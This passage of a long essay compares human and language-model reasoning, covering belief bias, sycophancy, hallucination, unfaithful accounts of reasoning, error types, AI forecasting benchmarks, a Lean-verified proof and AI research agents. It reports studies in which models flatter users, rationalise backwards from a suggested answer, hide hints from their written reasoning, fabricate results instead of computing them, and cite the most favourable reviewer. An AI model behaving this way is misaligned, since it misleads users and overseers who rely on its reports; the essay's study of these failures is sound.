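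The models seem to use one idea for both validity and truth, and Bertolazzi and colleagues did almost exactly what the test for confusion requires. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal state when it judged validity and when it judged truth, then added this difference to its internal state while it judged arguments. In Qwen3-14B, the bias fell from 21 points to 4 and accuracy rose from 87% to 97%, as expected if separating two confused ideas removes the errors they caused. But in Qwen2.5-32B, the bias fell from 35 points to 7 while accuracy rose by less than one point, so new errors must have replaced most of the old ones. Qwen3-14B's reported accuracy after this change is also identical, to two decimal places, to its accuracy with written reasoning. That may be a coincidence, but someone should repeat the experiment.

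Written reasoning reduced the bias but did not make the two directions less alike. A model that reasons in writing may therefore still confuse the two ideas, but avoid some errors by working through the problem before it answers. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from training text, in which valid arguments usually have true premises. If so, a model would have few chances to learn that an absurd argument can be valid.

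Researchers don't regard the problem as solved. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition in which systems judged 960 arguments, and the organizers lowered a system's accuracy score if its verdicts depended on whether the conclusion was believable. But on simple arguments of this type, the best models of 2025 were already less confused than people usually are.

### Biases that training adds

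A model can show a human bias more strongly than people do. For example, people often think it worse to cause harm by acting than to allow the same harm by doing nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compared how several models of the GPT-4o generation and 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. The models favoured doing nothing even more than the people did.

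In a second study with 474 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, but the people did not. A model with this tendency might say that a nurse shouldn't report a colleague's mistake and also that she shouldn't keep quiet about it. One of those answers must be wrong, however bad one thinks it is to do nothing. Cheung and colleagues then compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that both biases probably came from this training and were not just copied from the internet.

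The same stage of training helps explain why models agree with users against the evidence, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Training on such preferences rewards agreement as well as accuracy. Newer models still have the problem. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered competition mathematics problems to make the statements false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5 did best, but it still accepted the false statement 29% of the time.

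Going along with a false statement isn't always confusion. An employee who agrees with her boss's bad idea may know it is bad, while a student may try to prove a false theorem because she hasn't noticed the error. A researcher can test which case the model is closer to by asking it, in a separate conversation, whether the statement is true. If it answers no there but still writes a proof when a user requests one, it had the information it needed, and better explanations of the mathematics won't help much. Developers would have to reward it for disagreeing with false statements.

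### Defining a concept but failing to use it

People who can define a haiku can usually recognize one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so a few questions are enough to expose it.

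To state this exactly, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each example or definition x as right or wrong. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a keystone if

f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S together imply f = f\*

No person who misunderstands a concept answers all of its keystone questions correctly. A model may interpret the concept in ways that no person does, so it could answer them all correctly and still misunderstand it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that looked real from the front.

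"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to identify examples of the concepts, produce examples, and edit them. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that they didn't. When a model had defined a concept correctly, its reported failure rates averaged 0.55 for identifying examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

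The first of these figures is twice the actual error rate, which was about 28%. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate because a model could get half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing, and they wanted 1 to mean no better than chance. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the doubling but halves all three figures, although only the first had been doubled.

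The post's other objections are more important. Students often memorize definitions for an exam without being able to use them, so even in people, a correct definition doesn't reliably show understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues thought the tasks were easy enough for anyone who understood the concepts, but they didn't test any people. Some of the psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they are overreacting, and experts could reasonably disagree about which bias an example shows. The rhyming failures may also have a narrower cause, because a language model receives words as tokens rather than sounds.

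The study is more convincing where it compares a model's answers with each other. The researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query which it was. Across nine models, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time, with a rate of 32% for GPT-4o but only about 2% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason step by step. In a similar test, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers would be third cousins, then rejected its own answer. But DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the older DeepSeek-V3 on that test, so training models to reason hasn't consistently stopped them from contradicting themselves.

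Newer systems can still describe something correctly and then misuse it, though on much harder work. *PRBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of physics papers. The agents often described the methods well and wrote complete programs, but made decisive mistakes in carrying the methods out. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a model that correctly labelled a quantity in its program as an average over a whole layer, then used it as if it measured the flow through the surface. This is quite like the shopper's mistake, since the two quantities belong to the same layer but have different uses.

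A model can also get the right answer with the wrong rule. In a study of puzzles about coloured grids, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), people and models had to state the rule they found. Of the rules that worked, 5% of people's and 19% of the models' were not what the puzzles' designers intended. People also mentioned objects more often than the models did, and kept doing so when they found an unintended rule. The models mentioned objects less often in those cases, which suggests that their shortcuts differed from people's.

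People generally overrate their understanding of things they can use, such as zips, and find this out when they try to explain them. The models in these studies could explain concepts that they then failed to apply. The difference probably comes from how each learns. Most people have used a zip thousands of times without reading about one, while a model has read many definitions of a haiku but may have had much less practice at counting syllables. Asking for an explanation is therefore a good way to find gaps in a person's understanding, but a model should be tested by asking it to apply the concept.

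### Invented facts

Most people asked for a stranger's birthday will say they don't know it, but language models often give a date. Such an answer is a hallucination, a fluent and confident statement that is false or has no basis. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

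Models make errors partly because some facts don't follow any pattern. A model can work out how to spell an unfamiliar word from similar words, but nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues showed that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

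This explains why models don't know some facts, but not why they don't say so. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most of the popular tests they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's chance of being right is p and the test takes away c points for an error. A guess then earns, on average,

p − c(1 − p)

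If a model has a 20% chance of being right and wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess scores 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and a three-point penalty would raise this threshold to 75%.

Results that OpenAI published for two of its models show how much the scoring matters. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. By the usual scoring, which counts only right answers, o4-mini was slightly better. If each wrong answer had subtracted a point, o4-mini would have scored −51 out of 100 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

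Students guess in multiple-choice exams for the same reason, but outside exams, people usually face consequences for making up answers. New scoring would therefore give models an incentive that people already have to admit when they don't know. That wouldn't be enough by itself, because a model would also need to be able to tell which answers it doesn't know.

*PRBench* reports that some agents carrying out long tasks made up plausible-looking results instead of running the calculation. The cause may be similar to that of an invented date if developers reward finished work more than an admission of failure, though the study didn't test that. People fabricate data too, but a scientist who does it nearly always knows that she is cheating. It is unclear whether anything comparable is true of the agents, and we can't tell from their output alone.

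When a model invents someone's birthday, it usually isn't confused. It may keep every person and date distinct but lack the fact. Some hallucinations do involve confusion. A model that merges the careers of two scientists with the same name treats two people as one, as Fred did with his ants.

### False accounts of its own reasoning

Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total and finding the last digit separately. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach addition that way, but the researchers found no sign that the model had done so.

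The model probably learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training rewarded any internal procedure that gave the right total, while the explanations in its training data came from people who carry the 1. Similarly, people in the photograph experiment gave sensible reasons for a choice they hadn't made. In both cases, the explanation fits the result but doesn't come from the process that produced it. The model's answer may also be innocent, because "How did you get that?" can be a request to show that the total is right, and carrying the 1 does show that.

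That interpretation doesn't fit another of their examples. They asked the model for the whole-number part of 5 × cos(23423), which it couldn't calculate unaided, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote out the steps, gave the cosine as 0.8, and arrived at 4. The researchers could see from the network's internal activity that it had started from their answer and worked backwards to find a cosine that would produce it. The true cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. People do something similar when they reason towards a conclusion they want, though the model may have done it only because of its training, without wanting anything.

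A model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are more than a year old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

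Researchers can check a model's account of its reasoning better than psychologists can check a person's. They can compare the account with the network's computations or rerun the question without the hint, whereas a psychologist can't return a shopper to the moment before she chose her stockings. But tracing covers only part of what a network does, so it is easier to show that an account is false than that it is complete.

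### Systematic and erratic errors

Machine errors can be systematic, like those of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high, or erratic, like those of a scale that gives a different reading each time. Only systematic errors could be confusion, because a person who treats two ideas as one should keep making the same mistake, so it matters which kind becomes more common as models improve. The researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that more intelligent systems tend to behave less coherently, so that an advanced AI would more often be a "hot mess" than consistently pursue the wrong goal.

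Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running models on the same question many times, usually at least 30. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, which is squared bias plus variance. Suppose a scale reads exactly right half the time and four kilograms too high the other half. Its bias is 2, so its squared bias is 4, and its variance is also 4. Its error-incoherence is therefore one half.

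Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and a family of Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the erratic share of their error. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty alone doesn't explain this pattern. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more erratic, although about as accurate.

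Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as erratic or more so, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As network size increased, bias (systematic error) fell faster than variance (erratic error).

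Error-incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that is erratic rather than systematic, so it can rise even as both kinds of error fall. If a model halves its erratic errors and removes nearly all its systematic ones, almost all the remaining errors will be erratic. The result also depends on tasks with a clear right answer and a sensible training goal. Hägele and colleagues warn that where developers reward the wrong thing, systematic errors could come to make up most of the total as models get better at earning the reward. Rewarding models for agreeing with users may be an example.

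Other studies from 2026 found systematic errors. The environmental science tests included traps, which were questions that looked standard but had a detail that made the usual method wrong. Before running the tests, the researchers worked out the wrong answer that the usual method would give. In the clearest case, seven of the nine combinations of model and settings gave exactly that answer. The hardest traps were those where conditions had moved outside the range in which a formula applies, which is also where EQUATION failed with the feather. When they could solve the original question, the strongest combinations fell for the trap 3% of the time, compared with 36% for the weakest. *CogGym* similarly found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from rival companies, tended to match people poorly on the same experiments.

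These findings are compatible. Different models make the same mistake when a question invites a shortcut that leads to a wrong answer. In tasks with hundreds of steps and no such shortcut, small errors accumulate and each attempt fails differently. Future systems will probably do more of these long tasks, so I expect more of their failures to be erratic, but an AGI could still be consistently wrong on questions that invite such shortcuts.

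Erratic and systematic errors also need different remedies. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias didn't change. Averaging repeated answers therefore reduces erratic errors but not systematic ones, which a second model may share. Averaging also can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

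### Which machine errors are confusion

The table compares the main errors of people and language models. Several of the causes are likely rather than established.

| Error | Who makes it | Likely cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging an argument by its conclusion | People and many models | Treating "follows" and "is true" as one idea | Rejects valid arguments with absurd conclusions | Write out the steps |
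| Overrating one's own understanding | People | Mistaking what a thing does for how it works | Self-rating falls after trying to explain | Try to explain it |
| Defining a concept but misusing it | Models, and students who cram | Learning to explain and to use separately | Good definition, bad example | Test and train on use |
| Agreeing against the evidence | People and models | Rewards for pleasing others | Answer changes with the listener's opinion | Ask without giving an opinion |
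| Inventing facts | Mostly models | Rare facts, and grading that rewards guesses | Different confident answers each time | Penalize errors more than "I don't know" |
| Misdescribing one's own reasoning | People and models | Explanation doesn't come from the process | Reason fits the answer but not how it arose | Change the suspected cause and ask again |
| Erratic error | People and models | Slips that build up over long tasks | Answer changes on repetition | Combine several attempts |

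Belief bias is the clearest case of confusion among machine errors. Researchers have found that the ideas of validity and plausibility overlap inside the models, and separating them removed most of the bias and, in one model, most of the errors too. The mistake about the layer and its surface and hallucinations that merge two people are also good candidates, but someone would have to check whether one correction removes a whole group of errors. Potemkin understanding is harder to classify. A model that rejects its own examples holds ideas that don't fit together, but nobody has shown that it is treating two particular things as one.

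Most invented facts and erratic errors are not confusion, and neither is agreeing with a user's false claim when the model answers correctly if asked neutrally. A model that gives a false account of its reasoning would be confused only if it had a separate idea of how it reached the answer and mistook the textbook method for that. In the addition example, the model may have had no such idea, in which case it was ignorant of its own workings, as people mostly are of theirs.

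## Whether a machine would reason better about facts

A doctor who is clear about every medical concept can still make a wrong diagnosis because she hasn't seen the latest trial, has forgotten a test result, or is too sure of her first guess. Besides clear concepts, reasoning well about facts takes evidence, a memory for that evidence, valid inference, confidence that matches the evidence, indifference to which answer would be convenient, and a way to discover mistakes. A machine could do better than people at any of these, though each advantage has something that can cancel it.

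### Where a machine could have an advantage

A machine's clearest advantage is in gathering evidence. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of the writer's research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans for another. But these systems can't open every web page that a person can, and they lack knowledge people pick up from experience, such as how office politics usually goes. Reading more also doesn't always provide more evidence, because a thousand articles that repeat one press release provide about as much evidence as the press release itself.

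Memory is a more mixed case. A computer can store any number of documents without losing a word, but a language model doesn't automatically learn from what it reads while working, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. It has to keep notes outside itself and find the right one later. But being able to forget is useful, because a person who knows that a war broke out can't honestly work out what she would have predicted the week before. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how forecasting companies can give a system only the information available at a past date, change its instructions, and see whether it would have done better.

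Testing a model's forecasts on past questions works only if the model hasn't seen the outcomes, which can leak in through its training or through a web page edited after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* argues against trusting several published claims that models match the best human forecasters, because the claims come from such tests, where leaks are common.

A machine can work through thousands of steps of inference without getting tired or bored. But a valid argument from a false premise gives no reason to believe its conclusion, so skill at inference makes the quality of the evidence more important.

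A machine also lacks some of the interests that can bias people, such as shares in a drug company, a reputation to protect or a favourite team. Daniel Groos, who built a model that predicts the points players earn in fantasy football, told Reuters that people tend to be influenced by a spectacular performance or a favourite player (Reuters' *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026)). But the companies that train models have interests, and a model can learn a bias even if it has nothing to gain from it. For example, some models have learned to agree with their users against the evidence.

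That leaves confidence and correction, which are easier to compare because researchers can put numbers on them.

### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster says "70%" about each of a hundred events, about 70 of them happen. The most common score for forecasts of this kind is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For one yes-or-no event it is

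(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Take a kind of event that happens 70% of the time. Someone who always says 70% scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't. Her average is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Someone who always says 95% scores close to 0 when the event happens but 0.9025 when it doesn't, for an average of about 0.27. They favor the more likely outcome every time, but would still do better by always saying 50%, because confident mistakes add so much to the score.

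In general, if the event happens with frequency q and the forecaster always says p, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is the penalty for bad calibration, which a forecaster can eliminate by giving q as her forecast, but no forecast changes the first term. If nothing anyone could know distinguishes the events that will happen from those that won't, no intelligence can do better than 0.21.

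A forecaster can do better if something distinguishes the cases. Suppose 70% of patients with an illness recover, and a blood test divides them into two equal groups with recovery rates of 90% and 50%. A doctor who gives each group its own rate averages a score of 0.17, which is better than the 0.21 of a colleague who tells every patient 70%. Both doctors are perfectly calibrated, but the first uses more evidence. A machine could therefore beat a person on this score through better calibration, better evidence or both, and the score alone doesn't show which.

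People in groups are already fairly well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although they were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas. A machine that is better calibrated than most individuals may therefore be no better than a crowd. According to Telling the Future, AI forecasting systems are also sometimes too confident and sometimes apply probability wrongly, as human forecasters do.

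### Machines against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and AI systems for the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can have read the answers. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. A program generates the rest from databases, such as those of economic statistics. The human standard is set by superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate predictions. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

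In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first system to score higher than the superforecasters on the questions from prediction platforms. The institute considers these questions the better test of judgement because many are about one-off events, for which a database gives little guidance.

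"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data couldn't show a difference, which is weaker than showing that there isn't one. The comparison is also indirect because, according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*, 39 superforecasters made their predictions on a single day in July 2024, while the AI systems answered later questions. The institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on those questions, and it warns that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the machines were being compared with people who last took part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

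Dominus raised the less obvious problem that ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price for each question taken from a prediction platform. This price is the platform's own estimate, and it already contains a good deal of human judgement. On the benchmark's scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Repeating the price would score about 71 on these questions. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so both seem to have added something to the price. But of the 527 entries with enough results to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that no entry demonstrably beat it, not even the superforecasters'.

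ForecastBench's baseline models, which lack the research tools of a system like Cassi's, scored 51.5 when they couldn't see the market price and 68.1 when they could. Most of their apparent judgement therefore came from the crowd. The superforecasters also saw prices, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

Metaculus, another forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and machines compete in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The people won by 0.26 points per question, on a scale where zero is a tie. They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The summer difference was far from significant (p = 0.935), which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way.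 Either team could be slightly better, but a human lead as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely.

The individual results favour people a little more. Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. The near-tie holds only for the best machines, since a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027, which still looks reasonable.

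This makes another result from the same platform look less decisive than it did in the headlines. Hindustan Times reported that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI models took the top two places. But the Cup had hundreds of entrants, so the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Two weeks before the end, when AI systems held five of the top ten places, Telling the Future compared such tournaments to exhibition matches.

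Profits are even weaker evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, while his company's system missed the Cup's top five. His return was the sixth-best in the market's history, and with so many people betting, a few would make enormous returns partly by chance.

General-purpose chatbots may also do worse than systems built for forecasting. Reuters followed seven fantasy football teams that chatbots managed for the first eight rounds of the 2026–27 English season. The teams averaged 499 points, against 502 for the average human player, and were about 75 points behind the top 1,000. The chatbots were as disciplined as the best players about buying and selling footballers, but worse at choosing a captain, whose points count double.

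The best AI systems seem to be about as accurate as superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on questions that resolve within weeks or months. That would put them well ahead of ordinary forecasters, and they are much faster than people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Someone who needs a hundred forecasts by tomorrow may be better off with a machine even if it is slightly less accurate.

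### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check a mathematical proof almost at once if it is written in a suitable language, whereas a forecaster has to wait for the event. In Lean, the best known of these languages, a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from basic axioms and earlier results. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and that AI agents found formally checked answers to more than a dozen open questions.

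A much larger result followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points on one straight line. The positions of these points are closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too long for anyone to read.

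The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on the basis of four checks:

1. The statement was right. Experts had already vetted the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code compiled. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proved that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the code with the one in Mathlib, since a program can prove something slightly different from what its title claims.
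4. The proof was valid. Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it.

Lean's kernel can check a language model's work without circularity because it applies exact rules and does not guess. The kernel could still contain a bug, which is why the fourth check matters. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another written in a different programming language.

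This is about as strong as evidence of valid inference can get, but it is evidence about Alpöge and Claude together. By his account, he directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). He also claims a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, but the certificate doesn't cover that proof.

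The proof is weaker evidence of how reliably Claude reasons when nobody checks it. Because a checker rejects every faulty attempt, a system that is wrong 999 times in a thousand can still produce a flawless proof if it keeps trying. This doesn't diminish the achievement, since mathematicians also discard most of their attempts. But the proof doesn't show that the same model's unchecked argument about a drug is equally sound. Mathematicians already treat unchecked results with caution. In September 2026, Computational Complexity (2026) reported that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on equations for fluid flow, had held back one result because Lean had not finished verifying it.

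The mathematician James Maynard has noted that no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet say why. They are in a worse position than the child who learned that faulty wiring burned down her house, because she at least knew the cause. Better reasoning by machines can thus give people more knowledge without more understanding.

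### Research without a quick check

Most research doesn't come with a program that accepts or rejects the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work of this kind. They used the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers to write a paper on each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

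They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to broken computing environments and hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators on the project had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial ideas were also similar to the human researchers', but the agents had trouble deciding what the evidence showed and what to do next.

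In the persona study, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after about five. In the other study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents stopped before spending half of their money for model use.

AI reviewers, which the agents consulted throughout, raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the reviewers mixed serious objections with many trivial ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents generally responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of running a better experiment. When one reviewing tool gave a more favorable verdict than the rest, both agents cited it in their final reports.

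The agents did better on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents started with more appealing claims and dropped them when the experiments went badly, which people under pressure to publish do not always do. Indifference to the answer was therefore not enough to produce good research.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Peer review is also unreliable. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. More importantly, no human team attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors had taken months. Still, the agents' internal AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and a second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes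 on one of the questions. Newer models may do better.

Checking probably explains much of the contrast with mathematics. A Lean checker immediately detects a failed step in a proof, so the system can try again, and developers can reward it for succeeding. An agent gets no such feedback when its dataset is too small to support its conclusion. AI reviewers might eventually provide it, but because both papers were bad, the study couldn't show whether the AI reviewers recognized bad work or would have rejected any paper.

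### What more intelligence cannot supply

Some limits would apply to any reasoner, and the most obvious is missing evidence. In fantasy football, according to Groos, the hardest thing to predict is whether a player will appear at all, which may depend on an injury in training or a manager's change of mind. The evidence may not exist yet, or may exist only in the manager's head. An intelligent system could find traces that others overlooked, as historians do when they estimate the population of a vanished village from tax records or old pollen, but without any traces it could only give the right probability.

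Experiments also take time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes it read many sources, considered the 200 or more viruses involved, and put the chance at 7%. Nobody can score that forecast until 2040, and even then one outcome will be weak evidence of whether 7% was a good estimate. A machine might design a vaccine in a day, but testing whether its protection lasts five years would still take five years. Researchers can sometimes predict the result from an early sign, such as antibody levels, but they first have to wait long enough to learn that the sign is reliable.

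Other systems are unpredictable because small errors grow. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. An initial error e₀ will then have grown after t days to

e₀ × 2^(t/2)

A machine with measurements a thousand times as precise could forecast the weather only about 20 days further ahead, because an error that doubles every two days grows about a thousandfold in that time. The gain would be smaller in the real atmosphere, where very small errors grow faster. Intelligence helps here mainly by getting more out of each measurement, and the returns diminish quickly.

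Forecasting is also difficult because people react to forecasts. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Competition between machines might also leave even an excellent forecaster with little to add. Veniamin Veselovsky, a founder of Preseen, expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon. Prices would then already include most of what each system knows.

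The last limit is error that all of a reasoner's sources share. Averaging removes much less of the error when forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of n forecasters has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Averaging ten forecasts whose errors are uncorrelated leaves a tenth of the variance of a single forecaster's error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging leaves 55%, and adding more forecasters can't bring it below half. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so ten of them may be equivalent to far fewer than ten independent forecasters.

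For about three decades, biology textbooks repeated the same error, giving the number of human chromosomes as 48. A machine that had read all of them in 1950 would have been confident and wrong. At most, a very good reasoner would have noticed how few original counts the books relied on and asked for a new count. In 1956, Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan reported the right number, 46, after using a better method of preparing cells for examination.

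### Questions nobody can score

Most questions in forecasting tests are about whether something will happen. People making decisions usually want to know what would happen if they took one action or another, which is Woodward's "What if things had been different?" applied to the future. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a better test.

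Even a good conditional forecast may not answer the question. Suppose a system predicts that unemployment will be higher if the central bank cuts interest rates. The forecast could be accurate because central banks tend to cut rates when the economy is weakening, even if the cut itself creates jobs. A government that relied on the forecast to avoid a cut would then make things worse. To find out what the cut does, someone has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which can't be observed. Doctors get round this by giving a treatment to a random half of a large group of patients, but nobody can do the same with a country's only central bank.

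How confidently we can say that machines reason better about facts therefore depends on how quickly and clearly their answers can be checked. In mathematics that a computer can check, the case is already strong and includes a verified proof resolving a problem that had been open for more than 160 years. In short-term forecasting, the best systems now perform roughly as well as the best people. They may plausibly surpass people there, and in parts of medicine and engineering where results come quickly, because developers can use those results to improve the systems. In open-ended research, the little evidence available suggests that people still do better. If a future AGI explained the fall of the Roman Republic more convincingly than any historian, we could check its dates and documents, but we could not rerun history to test the explanation.

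## Whether a more intelligent machine would be wiser

*The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2018) uses a letter to the advice columnist Abigail Van Buren to show that intelligence and wisdom can lead to different advice. A woman wrote that her husband liked to show political news clips to visiting friends around election time. She thought the friends were only being polite, and she asked how to persuade him to stop, which he had refused to do. An intelligent person might gather evidence for her side, perhaps by listing every evening he had spoiled. Even if the list were accurate, he might respond by inviting only friends who share his views, or by starting a list about her. A wise person would first consider what his motives were, whether the habit would pass, and what the friends wanted.

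### What wisdom is

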